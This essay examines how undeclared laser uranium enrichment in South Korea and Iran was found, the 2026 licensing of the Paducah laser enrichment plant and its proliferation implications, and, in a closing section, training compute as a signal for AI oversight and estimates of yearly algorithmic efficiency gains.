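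The institute had studied lasers since the mid-1960s, with some foreign help, and had done at least ten AVLIS-related experiments with uranium since 1993. Its official project was to separate isotopes of other elements. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* names gadolinium, which absorbs neutrons, as the original target. A laboratory can therefore have a legitimate reason to own nearly everything it needs for a uranium experiment.

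The IAEA had already asked to visit the laboratory in December 2002 and again in April 2003 to confirm what the institute was doing there, and South Korea refused both times. In February 2004 South Korea brought into force its Additional Protocol, an agreement that obliges a country to tell the IAEA more about its nuclear research and to admit inspectors to more places. Inspectors visited the laser centre that March, but South Korea would not let them take samples until it had submitted its first declaration under the protocol. It also kept saying that its laser enrichment research had involved no nuclear material.

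South Korea admitted the experiments in that declaration, which it submitted on 23 August 2004. By then, inspectors had been asking about the building where they took place for 20 months. The government told the IAEA that it had learned of the work only in June, and that only the institute's president had authorised it. The Nautilus Institute suggests that the laboratory thought it could conceal the experiments because the amount of uranium was so small. If the government's account is true, a state laboratory hid the work from its ministry for four years.

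Uranium accounting would not have revealed the experiments either, because the metal came from a stock of about 154 kg that the institute had never reported. The institute had made this stock in the 1980s, mostly or entirely from uranium in imported phosphate ore. The IAEA could not confirm how much metal South Korea had made, because the country had dismantled the laboratories in 1994.

Sampling did work elsewhere in South Korea. In 1997 the IAEA found two particles of uranium with traces of plutonium at a research reactor in Seoul. They came from an undeclared plutonium experiment 15 years earlier, in 1982, which South Korea acknowledged in March 2004. Samples from the laser centre might have exposed the enrichment too, but inspectors first needed permission to take them.

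ElBaradei reported to the IAEA's Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the agency, that the quantities were not significant, but he called the failure to report them a matter of serious concern. He found no sign that the experiments had continued. The board finished its discussion in November 2004 with a conclusion read by its chair (IAEA, 2004).

### Iran's four suppliers

Iran worked on laser enrichment for longer and spread the work over more projects. Between 1975 and 1998 it signed contracts with four foreign suppliers, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004). The equipment from the first contract never worked properly. The second ended in the political upheaval of the late 1970s, before Iran had received everything.

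The third contract, signed in 1991, gave Iran a working AVLIS laboratory in Tehran and 50 kg of natural uranium metal, which Iran did not report. The supplier had to show that the laboratory could make one milligram of uranium enriched to 3 percent in at most eight hours. At that rate, a laboratory working day and night would take about 760,000 years to collect 25 kg of uranium-235. The laboratory exceeded the required enrichment, with a highest average of 8 percent and a peak of 13 percent. It worked fairly well until 1994, when the foreign scientists finished their part. After that, constant technical problems prevented the Iranian team from separating isotopes successfully. From 1993 to 2000 the team vaporised about 500 grams of uranium and collected only milligrams of enriched product.

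The fourth contract was for a pilot plant at Lashkar Ab'ad, designed to enrich uranium to between 3.5 and 7 percent. IAEA experts thought the design could have produced HEU if Iran had received all of the equipment. The supplier could not get export licences for some of it, and Iran had little success buying those items elsewhere. Iran instead moved lasers from the Tehran laboratory to the plant and ran experiments for a few months at most, ending in January 2003. It declared an enrichment of 0.8 percent, barely above natural uranium's 0.7 percent, and the IAEA's samples were consistent with that. The separation factor was about 1.1 at the pilot plant, compared with about 12 at best in the laboratory.

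The IAEA has given two figures for the uranium used in the experiments at Lashkar Ab'ad, neither of them enough for a weapon. Its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) gives 22 kg of metal, and its report a year later gives about 500 grams. The larger figure may be the metal that Iran brought to the site and the smaller one the metal it vaporised.

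Export controls did more to limit Iran's pilot plant than inspectors, who did not yet know about it. The supplier needed export licences, which gave officials in at least one country reason to ask why Iran wanted the equipment. The licences were not granted, but the IAEA does not name the country or explain why, so it is unclear whether anyone there suspected enrichment. The same controls would have had less effect on South Korea, which developed its AVLIS equipment in its own institute and made its own uranium metal.

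### How Lashkar Ab'ad came out

The National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group that had exposed Natanz in August 2002, named the Lashkar Ab'ad site at a press conference on 27 May 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). A 2004 analysis on Iran Watch dates the group's information on the site to earlier press conferences, in August 2002 and February 2003. The Congressional Research Service warned that the exile groups' claims had not always been accurate, but thought they had given the IAEA leverage to investigate.

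The IAEA began asking about laser enrichment in February 2003. In May Iran acknowledged a large laser research programme but denied that any of it involved enrichment. It dismantled the pilot plant the same month. Inspectors asked in May to see Lashkar Ab'ad. Iran let them in on 12 August and described the site as a laboratory for fusion research and for studying how matter absorbs light. It allowed them to take samples there on 6 October. On 21 October, after a senior official had promised full disclosure, Iran admitted to the four contracts and the enrichment experiments. A week later it showed inspectors the equipment and the metal.

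Iran Watch dates the confirmation to the August visit, but Iran kept denying the enrichment for two more months. The visit helped by giving inspectors specific questions to press. Iran made its admission under heavy diplomatic pressure, since the IAEA's board had given it until the end of October to disclose its enrichment work.

In 2002, inspectors had also noticed that Iran had added equipment for making natural uranium metal to a uranium conversion plant it was building at Isfahan. Iran said the metal was for shielding, or for gaining experience in case it chose a type of reactor that uses metal fuel. It later admitted that it had also meant to use the metal in its laser programme. A secret SILEX programme would not leave this clue, because it would use UF6, which a country with declared centrifuges already has a good reason to make.

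Swabs were less helpful, because the IAEA found no uranium particles on the two instruments Iran had used at a centre in Karaj to measure how far the laser programme had enriched its uranium. Iran also told inspectors that it had thrown away much of the uranium as waste, so an exact account was impossible. In 2004 the IAEA concluded only that Iran's description was consistent with the information it had.

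### Suspicion after 2003

Iran told the IAEA in 2004 that it would continue laser research but had no plans to resume laser enrichment. In February 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad claimed in a speech on the anniversary of the Iranian revolution that Iran could enrich uranium with lasers. Ford compared this claim with Iran's earlier assurance that it had stopped.

In 2013 David Albright and Serena Kelleher-Vergantini of the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, argued that Iran might still be pursuing laser enrichment. According to NTI's *Lashkar Ab'ad*, they cited satellite images of substantial construction at the old site and Iranian papers on lasers. The Algemeiner's *Despite Sanctions, Iran Continues Uranium Laser Enrichment* (2013) reported that they also cited the secrecy of the earlier programme and the 2010 speech, though its headline presented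 their suspicion as fact. The researchers recommended more sanctions.

Arms Control Law's *New ISIS/Albright Report on Lashkar Ab'ad* (2013), a post on a legal blog, objected that Albright treated any construction at a site with an alleged nuclear past as a sign of renewed nuclear work. The objection is fair, because Iran had openly continued laser research and new buildings are as consistent with that as with enrichment. But the overhead images were a reasonable ground for asking to visit. They could be useful only because exiles had identified the site ten years earlier, and even then nobody could tell from them what the lasers inside were for.

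More recent disputes between Iran and the IAEA have mostly concerned Iran's enriched uranium, its declared plants and older undeclared sites. Inspectors have lost most of their access since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The IAEA reported in 2026 that it could not say whether Iran had suspended all enrichment, according to JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium*. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* (2026) reported that Iran had declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, shortly before the bombing, and that the agency still did not know exactly where it was. Under these conditions inspectors would have little chance of finding a laser laboratory or a small centrifuge hall.

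### Whether lasers hid better than other methods

All three countries kept their laser work from the IAEA for years, as the critics would expect, but each also hid nuclear work that did not involve lasers. The table gives the approximate time from the start of each activity until the IAEA learned of it, based on the IAEA's reports, the Iraq Survey Group, and Davis and Kay.

| Undeclared work | Began | IAEA learned of it | Years |
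|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, lasers | 1981 | 1991 or later | 10 or more |
| Iraq, rest of the secret programme | 1981 | 1991 | 10 |
| South Korea, laser experiments with uranium | 1993 | 2004 | 11 |
| South Korea, plutonium separation | 1982 | 2004 (traces in 1997) | 22 |
| South Korea, chemical enrichment | 1979 | 2004 | 25 |
| Iran, lasers | 1991 | 2003 | 12 |
| Iran, centrifuges | 1985 | 2003 | 18 |

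In South Korea and Iran, the laser work stayed hidden for less time than work using other methods. That doesn't show that lasers are easier to find, because the other work started earlier and much of it came out in the same investigations. It does suggest that inspectors of the time had trouble finding small experiments of any kind. Access, questions and informants led the IAEA to the three laser programmes, while heat, power use and satellite images did not lead it to any of them.

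These were also laboratories and one unfinished pilot plant, whereas Slakey and Cohen feared a hidden plant that could supply weapons. South Korea used 3.5 kg of uranium metal, while a plant like Snyder's would need several tonnes of natural uranium a year. The three cases therefore show that a country can do the early research unseen, which would shorten the warning that others get, but not that it could hide production.

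### Why the amounts were so small

Iraq, South Korea and Iran all tried laser enrichment, and inspectors could not confirm that any of them made even a gram of enriched uranium. People who doubt that the technology will spread can cite this record, and Iraq and Iran are good evidence for their view. Iraq spent seven years without a confirmed result, and Iran's laboratory stopped separating isotopes once its foreign experts had finished. Iran's pilot plant then did far worse than the laboratory, but it was missing equipment, so the drop reflects Iran's difficulty in buying lasers as well as the difficulty of the process.

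South Korea is weaker evidence, because its scientists reached high enrichment within months and then stopped, and nothing in the IAEA's findings suggests that they had tried to produce more. South Korea also had advanced industry. Livermore, with far more money, had run AVLIS on a much larger scale. The small amounts in Iraq and Iran may therefore reflect weak industry and blocked purchases more than a limit of laser enrichment itself.

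The results are also a poor guide to SILEX. Some of Iran's problems were with the equipment for vaporising metal, which SILEX does not need. SILEX has the difficulties with gas that Snyder described, which neither Iran nor South Korea faced in its AVLIS work. A country that failed at AVLIS in the 1990s might do better with a gas process today, or fail for new reasons.

### Programmes nobody found

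The record includes only programmes that came to light, and unusual events exposed them. Iraq lost a war, South Korea chose to accept the Additional Protocol, and exiles exposed Iran while the IAEA's board was pressing it for answers. Kemp's count of countries that have tried laser enrichment also leaves out any programmes that remain secret. A successful secret programme would be the most important case for this question, and its government would have the strongest reason to hide it.

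Even Iran's "full" disclosure of October 2003 was incomplete. In June 2025 Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, reported that three undeclared sites had been part of a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s (UN News, 2025). The evidence included man-made uranium particles that Iran had failed to explain credibly. The IAEA has not linked these sites to lasers, but the programme overlapped with Iran's laser experiments. The agency took two more decades to reach its conclusion, even though it was inspecting Iran closely, and it still could not determine whether the nuclear material from the sites remained outside safeguards.

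## The Paducah plant, licensed in November 2026

On 30 November 2026 the NRC licensed GLE to build and run a laser enrichment plant near Paducah, Kentucky, beside the diffusion plant that closed in 2013. GLE has not yet decided whether to build the plant, which would be the first anywhere to enrich uranium with lasers on a commercial scale. The project is public, and its location, acreage and expected truck traffic are all in published documents. But if the plant works, it could make laser enrichment more attractive to other governments and give more people and suppliers experience with it.

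### A stockpile of tails

The project began with the large amounts of UF6 tails that the old Paducah plant left behind. These tails still contain about 0.25 percent uranium-235, roughly a third of the natural level, according to the NRC's draft *Environmental Impact Statement for the Global Laser Enrichment, LLC License Application* (2026), which the agency published for comment in March. In November 2016 the Department of Energy agreed to sell GLE about 200,000 tonnes of tails, which the company would enrich back to the natural level and sell as a substitute for mined uranium.

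Some press reports call this material spent nuclear fuel, including *Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommend license for Global Laser Enrichment’s Paducah site*, from the local radio station WKMS. This is wrong because tails are left over from enrichment, which happens before fuel is made. Published quantities also differ, and an older NRC page gives about 300,000 tonnes for the same 40-year agreement. The larger figure probably counts the full weight of the UF6, and the smaller one only the uranium, which is about two-thirds of that weight.

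The separative work formula shows how much enrichment this takes. Suppose the plant strips the tails from 0.25 to 0.10 percent uranium-235, an assumed figure. Each kilogram of natural-grade uranium then needs

F = (0.711 − 0.10) / (0.25 − 0.10) ≈ 4.1 kg

of old tails and leaves 3.1 kg of new ones. The work is

4.87 + 3.07 × 6.89 − 4.07 × 5.96 ≈ 1.8 SWU

GLE profits only if a kilogram of natural uranium sells for more than the cost of 1.8 SWU plus handling the material. Re-enriching tails is therefore most profitable when uranium is expensive and enrichment is cheap. CSIS describes the Paducah tails as uneconomical to process with centrifuges, so GLE's plan depends on lasers being cheaper.

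### Five years of doubt

In 2016, the year of the contract, General Electric and Hitachi announced they wanted to leave GLE. Silex Systems at one point announced it would abandon its attempt to buy a majority of GLE. The NRC page, last updated in December 2020, still describes GLE as shutting down its operations and preparing its materials for storage or disposal.

By then, Silex and Cameco had agreed to take over, on conditions that included a change to the tails contract. The Department of Energy signed that change in June 2020, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE's six LEU contracts add two laser enrichers to the HALEU lineup*. (HALEU is uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 percent.) General Electric and Hitachi left in 2021.

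The market has since improved. US reactors use about 13 million SWU a year and US plants supply about 4.8 million, according to NTI, so the government wants more enrichment at home. GLE acquired land next to the old diffusion plant in 2024 through a swap arranged by local officials and the state wildlife agency. That December the Department of Energy chose GLE as one of the companies that could compete to supply the government with LEU.

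### Who judged the demonstration a success

In 2025 GLE tested its process on a large scale at the Wilmington test loop. It announced that the tests had succeeded and that an independent third party had confirmed "technology readiness level 6". The NRC's draft environmental statement mentions this confirmation, citing GLE's announcement, but does not name the reviewer. The statement does not assess the demonstration, because the NRC placed the technical readiness of laser enrichment outside its scope.

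Readiness levels run from 1, for a basic idea, to 9, for a system in normal use. Level 6 usually means that a prototype or pilot-scale system has worked in realistic conditions. CSIS takes GLE's announcement as a sign that the technology had worked at industrial scale, which is a stronger claim. GLE is still working on level 7, which usually means a full-scale demonstration.

The 2025 result is better evidence than the company's earlier claims because it had an outside reviewer. But the announcement leaves open the questions John Lyman raised after his 2005 visit, especially how much gas the lasers reach and how much electricity they use. USEC's cancellation of AVLIS also showed that a large demonstration does not guarantee a commercial plant.

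### A licence without a decision to build

Global Laser Enrichment (GLE) finished its application for the Paducah Laser Enrichment Facility (PLEF) in June 2025, and the NRC accepted it for review on 4 August. In *NRC accepts GLE application to license the PLEF*, the company said it hoped for a quick review, in line with President Trump's May 2025 order to reform the agency. The NRC took 16 months from acceptance to license the plant, two months less than planned. The Wilmington licence had taken 39 months from application.

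The licence allows GLE to do up to 6 million SWU a year and enrich uranium to at most 8 percent, the same limits as at Wilmington. It also allows GLE to turn tails into as much as 2,000 tonnes of natural-grade uranium a year, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026). At the assumed tails level of 0.10 percent, that would take 3.6 million SWU a year, which would be on top of the 6 million if that limit covers only LEU.

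WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* puts the plant's cost at $1.76 billion. GLE began clearing the site in late November 2026, plans to start construction in 2027 and aims to produce uranium by 2030. The plant would not reach full capacity until 2036, according to the NRC.

GLE's chief executive, Stephen Long, said after the licence was issued that the company was working towards the milestones it needs for a final investment decision. Michael Goldsworthy, who still runs Silex, also described the plant's future as "subject to" that decision. When the NRC published its draft statement, GLE did not yet have detailed design plans and had not applied for several state and county permits, including the one for air emissions.

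Cameco, which owns 49 percent of GLE, agreed in September 2026 to buy everything the plant produces. According to Freedom Bunker's *NRC Clears GLE’s Paducah Laser Enrichment Plant Two Months Early* (2026), Cameco would pay the average price it gets under its own long-term contracts, minus selling costs. This leaves GLE exposed to falling prices.

In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $900 million each to three of GLE's rivals, Centrus, General Matter and Orano, and $28 million to GLE. Silex's shares lost a third of their value in one session. At least two of the rivals, Centrus and Orano, plan to use centrifuges.

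If every planned US plant opens, the country could also have more enrichment capacity than it needs. Jefferies, an investment bank, estimated that capacity would reach 119 percent of US needs in 2031 and 132 percent from 2032, counting GLE's full 6 million SWU. Those dates are probably too early, because GLE does not expect to reach that capacity until 2036. But a surplus could still discourage investors, and GLE shelved Wilmington partly because of a weak market.

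### Proliferation outside the scope

The NRC had refused in 2013 to require proliferation assessments from applicants, and its environmental review of Paducah did not include one. The NRC lists "nonproliferation" and the application of IAEA safeguards among the issues outside the scope of the draft statement. When the agency asked what the review should cover, members of the public raised the spread of nuclear weapons, but the staff put their comments among those that would "not be considered further".

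This follows from the NRC's earlier reading of the environmental law as applying to effects on the United States. The draft statement would have been a natural place to point readers to the public explanation of non-proliferation in licensing that the commissioners ordered in 2013, but the list of excluded issues gives only the single word.

The staff also wrote a safety evaluation, which according to the draft statement is meant to protect the health and safety of workers and the public. The NRC checked GLE's plans for security and for what it calls safeguards, the company's duty to protect and account for its uranium. The security and safeguards rules make theft or diversion at Paducah less likely, but they do not address whether other governments could copy the process and hide a plant.

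In March 2026 NRC (2026) invited anyone whose interests the licence might affect to request a hearing. The Kentucky Resources Council, an environmental law group, and two Paducah residents filed a petition, whereas nobody had requested a hearing at Wilmington. An October report by WKMS describes the petition as a challenge before the NRC, which the agency dismissed in July, although the station has also called it a lawsuit. The NRC rejected the council's appeal in October, when it issued the final environmental statement.

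The council's petition questioned whether the Department of Energy could legally sell the tails to GLE, and argued that the NRC had not studied the site's environment closely enough. TMIA, a group that campaigns on nuclear safety, made similar objections in its *Update on Paducah Enrichment*. It criticized the NRC for relying on a general environmental study written for reactors, although no laser plant had ever run at commercial scale. The NRC used that study only for issues that it considered common to reactors and enrichment plants.

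Even if the NRC had granted a hearing, neither of the council's arguments would have tested the Wilmington critics' claim that the Atomic Energy Act requires the agency to consider proliferation.

### Whether inspectors will see the plant

The US government left GLE's testing areas off the list of sites open to the IAEA, and the NRC's draft statement does not settle whether the government will offer the Paducah plant to the IAEA. Some commenters asked about reporting to the IAEA, but the NRC treated international safeguards as outside its environmental review.

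IAEA access would be useful mainly for giving inspectors experience, since it would do little to prevent an American bomb when the United States already has nuclear weapons. The IAEA has monitored centrifuge plants for decades, but there has never been a commercial laser plant for it to monitor. At Paducah, inspectors could learn how to measure the uranium passing through a laser plant and which traces or equipment might reveal a secret one.

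Secrecy would limit what inspectors could learn from the plant. The NRC left details of the process out of its draft statement because they are proprietary and subject to export controls, and in many cases may be classified. Inspectors could still count cylinders, weigh uranium and take samples without seeing the lasers, which would help them check a declared plant. They would learn less about how to recognise an undeclared one, because that depends partly on the equipment the US government wants to protect.

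### Proposals for controls and safeguards

CSIS and NTI both published warnings around the time of the Paducah review. They wanted export controls and safeguards to catch up before laser enrichment spreads, but neither asked the government to stop the plant. NTI expects a covert programme to remain difficult even with lasers. CSIS considers the process well beyond the reach of terrorists, but warns that a government with advanced industry might need fewer facilities and less time to make weapons material, and might leave fewer visible signs.

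Both call for tighter export controls. CSIS's list covers high-power infrared lasers, precision optical assemblies, vacuum systems that can handle UF6, and specialised control software. The Iranian case supports this, since a lack of export licences held back the pilot plant at Lashkar Ab'ad. It also shows that some governments already controlled some laser equipment before 2003, so the proposals would extend existing controls.

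Hospitals, factories and universities buy many kinds of laser, so broad controls would burden a large trade and leave officials checking many applications for harmless uses. Narrower rules would be easier to enforce but would miss general-purpose parts. Controls also do little against a country that can make its own equipment, as South Korea did. The vacuum systems on CSIS's list may be a better target than the optics, because few ordinary businesses need equipment that can handle UF6.

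NTI also wants governments to declare more of their laser activities to the IAEA. South Korea admitted its experiments in its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, which suggests that a duty to declare can reveal hidden work. Both South Korea and Iran had presented their laser laboratories as doing other research, so a rule that covered such work would give inspectors a reason to visit before they suspected enrichment.

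A government could still lie in its declaration, but a false declaration would itself be a breach, so inspectors who found an undeclared laser laboratory would not have to prove at once that anyone had enriched uranium there. The burden would depend on how many ordinary laser laboratories the rule covered, which NTI does not specify.

CSIS also wants the IAEA to develop environmental sampling for laser enrichment, monitor purchases and train inspectors to recognise signs specific to lasers. It proposes that companies share design information early, accept frequent IAEA inspections and document the flow of uranium through their plants. GLE could not do all of this on its own, because the US and Australian governments have classified parts of SILEX.

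Sampling is the least certain of these. UF6 leaks might be detectable, but conversion and centrifuge plants would leak it too, so a leak would be better evidence of uranium work than of the method used. Better sampling would help most where inspectors already had access to a suspect building.

### A plant in plain view

The Paducah plant would have nearly every signature that satellites and local observers could look for. The site covers 322 acres, more than three times the area of the Wilmington site. GLE had no detailed design yet, so it assumed in its environmental report that construction could disturb the whole site. The plans include cooling towers, two electrical substations and five storage areas for uranium cylinders. At full capacity, about 350 people would work there, and trucks would make about 900 deliveries of feed, 300 shipments of product and 800 shipments of tails a year.

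Using lasers does not remove most of these features. According to the NRC, the plant would receive and handle uranium much as other enrichment plants do, and only the separation step would differ. Any plant that enriches thousands of tonnes of uranium needs room for it, whatever separation method it uses. Snyder's modelled weapons-scale plant would have about 1/670 of GLE's licensed capacity, and would need correspondingly little uranium and storage. The size of the Paducah plant is therefore no reason to think that a small secret plant would be easy to detect.

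The plant's power use is harder to predict. In a 2013 notice, the NRC expected Wilmington to use about as much energy as a centrifuge plant, but its 2026 draft lists lower electricity use than existing technologies among the benefits of SILEX. The draft's introduction is more cautious, attributing the claims of lower energy intensity and a smaller footprint to GLE, which was comparing its process with earlier laser methods.

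Producing 6 million SWU a year would take an average of about 34 megawatts at the 50 kWh per SWU of a modern centrifuge plant, or about 7 megawatts at Snyder's upper limit of 10 kWh. The old diffusion plant next door drew far more, at least 900 megawatts. If GLE builds the plant, outsiders could for the first time check these estimates against the electricity supply and floor area of a working laser plant.

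### What a working plant could spread

The most important thing to spread from Paducah might be the knowledge that laser enrichment is profitable. GLE's test loop and announcements have not provided the industrial-scale proof that Slakey and Cohen wanted to delay, but several years of sales to Cameco would. Other governments would then have more reason to fund laser research and to persist through early failures, as Iraq did not.

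This would matter most to countries that have skilled engineers but doubt that lasers are worth the money. Ford pointed out that countries that want a bomb have never needed commercial proof. A new plant would do little to change their motives, and Kemp's work on centrifuges suggests that many of them already have a simpler route. Paducah would add most to the danger if laser plants were both easier to build and harder to find than centrifuge plants, but the public evidence does not yet support both claims.

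Workers could take more specific knowledge with them. GLE expects up to 1,150 workers in the year when construction, start-up and operation overlap. Few of them would know how the separation equipment works, and those who did would need clearances. But the licence runs for 40 years, so the company would have to protect its secrets through several generations of staff. Khan took centrifuge designs from a European programme even though it also had security rules.

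The plant could also make laser enrichment easier for others through its suppliers. GLE would need lasers, optics and gas-handling equipment for a plant far larger than its test loop, and it may have to pay manufacturers to develop them. Those firms would gain skills and production lines they could use for other customers. Orders that would have looked strange when only GLE wanted such equipment might then look routine. But a small group of experienced suppliers would also recognize enrichment equipment, and could warn officials about suspicious orders if the law required it.

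GLE is no longer the only company developing laser enrichment. In December 2024 the Department of Energy awarded LEU contracts to six companies, according to ANS, including GLE and a second laser enricher, Laser Isotope Separation Technologies. That US company is working on a form of CRISLA, which also uses UF6. It had no licensed commercial plant, so GLE remains well ahead. But its presence shows that private investors and the US government consider laser enrichment worth pursuing even though no one has run a commercial plant.

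National programmes are harder to count. Kemp's 2012 count of at least 27 countries includes those that had stopped working on laser enrichment, so it does not show which are working on it now. The Paducah plant would make this more important to know, because a government that had abandoned its research for lack of results could see that someone else had succeeded.

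## How fast the computing needed for a given AI capability is falling

Inspectors looking for a secret enrichment plant can watch for buildings, power lines, purchases and missing uranium. Outsiders trying to judge whether an unreleased AI model might be dangerous have much less evidence, and the best early indication is the amount of computing used to train it. Training uses a huge body of text to adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It takes so many arithmetic operations that only a few organisations can afford the largest runs. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations, and published estimates of the yearly reduction range from about threefold to sixtyfold.

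### What a large training run gives away

A developer can work out the size of a training run before starting it. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, use a standard approximation:

FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) takes about 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first model to pass that level, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). A model's abilities are harder to know in advance than its training compute, and some may be discovered only after its release.

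The same figure gives a rough idea of the equipment. Suppose that a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it does about 3.1 × 10^21 operations. A run of 10^25 FLOP then needs

10^25 / (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 3,200 chips

and about 4.5 megawatts. That much power is not conspicuous, and is close to what Union Carbide's analysts expected a small secret centrifuge plant to draw in 1960. The chips are a better signature, because few firms make them and a buyer of thousands has to deal with one of those firms, a reseller or a cloud company.

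Larger runs are easier to notice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest have probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of that size would need 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts, which is more power than a modern centrifuge plant with the capacity GLE has licensed at Paducah would use.

SWU and FLOP both measure work, not energy. At given feed and tails levels, producing a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes the same number of SWU today as in 1945. The efficiency trend that worried Slakey and Cohen reduces the electricity needed for each SWU. But better training methods reduce the number of FLOP needed for a given AI capability, so a fixed FLOP limit allows more capable models every year.

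### Defining the saving

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed to reach a fixed capability. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write this factor as f(C) in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, where C is the number of operations an old method needs to reach a certain test result. A new method then needs only C / f(C). If the old method takes 10^24 FLOP and the new one takes 2 × 10^23, the factor is 5.

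The methods include better model designs, better ways of adjusting the parameters, and better data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, prefers the term "software progress" in its 2026 newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress* because much of the gain may come from data. A developer that filters out poor text, or adds text written to teach particular skills, can train a better model with the same compute.

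Researchers estimate the factor for the largest models by comparing models from different years, because nobody can measure it directly without training those models again with old methods. They need to know each model's compute, capability and release date, but many developers keep their compute secret, and tests of capability soon become too easy to separate the best models.

### Three times a year, from text prediction

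Ho and colleagues' 2024 paper covers 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They used results on three standard collections of text, which measure how well a model predicts the next token, and they fitted a formula in which errors shrink as the model and its data grow:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the prediction error, and A, B, α and β are constants. They then assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and that both effects grow by a steady percentage each year. If better methods doubled both the effective number of parameters and the effective amount of data every 16 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

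"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" estimated that the compute needed for a given prediction error halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. That is a fall by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year, usually rounded to 3. The interval corresponds to a factor of about 1.8 to 5.3 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives "roughly 2-6x per year", citing a 2024 study, so that range also describes past progress.

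The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model first learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions or reason through problems. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho accepts in an Epoch AI article that this could be a serious flaw. The researcher Parker Whitfill calculated that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower. Updated data also widened the estimate's interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

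### Six times a year, from many tests at once

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get round the problem of tests that become too easy. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) and placed every model on a single scale of capability. They then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k log F + b

The slope k gives the capability that extra compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb / k). The team estimated k at 0.168 and Δb at 0.297, so

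exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on the slope k, because if k is small, little of the improvement came from compute and the rest must have come from methods. The team could estimate k only from 12 models in three families of Meta's Llama. Two families gave yearly reductions in compute by factors of 4 and 5, while the third gave 20, and the team could not identify why. Including the uncertainty within each family, the range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. The central estimate rose to 9 when the team used the models with the best methods rather than the most capable ones.

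### Sixteen to sixty times a year, for catching up

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest well-known estimate. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The paper examines how quickly later developers could match a capability after someone had first reached it. For each of several capability levels, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before. The models date from 2023 to 2025, and their capability scores come from an index that averages ten benchmarks.

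The estimated yearly reductions in computing ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold, so the method is noisy. The median was 16-fold, and an average that gave more weight to the better-documented capability levels was 57-fold, which the analyst rounded to 60. After taking earlier research into account, the analyst expected a 20-fold reduction the following year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

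Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and scored higher. But the newer model reasons at length before it answers, so it is more expensive to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

A critic in the online discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two wastefully trained models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, made later ones look efficient. The analyst removed both, which lowered the average only to 44× per year and left the median at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections still stand. Developers of newer models are more likely to have optimised them for the benchmarks, or to have test questions in their training data, and either would make catching up look faster than it is. But the critic agreed that 3× per year was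 too low an estimate for catching up, and forecast that the compute needed would fall about thirteenfold over the next year on MIRI's measure.

### Estimates from 2026

In February 2026 Epoch AI's best guess was that the computing needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, counting both pre-training and post-training, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Epoch AI called the evidence "pretty shoddy" and said the guess might change from day to day.

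*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) points to slower progress. It estimates that methods shared by all developers improved by a factor of 7.5 while compute for the most advanced models grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. If that compute grew about 5 times a year, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates, the period lasted a little over five years, and shared methods improved by a factor of only about 1.5 a year. Methods that developers kept to themselves made a larger difference, with some developers needing up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same capability.

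The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), works out to a fall by a factor of about 2.5 a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli mainly wanted to know how fast the compute needed to run a model is falling, rather than the compute needed to train one. His main source measures the compute open models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science, and he pooled it with three estimates based on training.

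| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, measured by text prediction | 3 times | 1.8 to 5.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training, measured by many benchmarks | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Catching up with an earlier model | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training, a best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 |
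| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly the compute needed to run a model | 2.5 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

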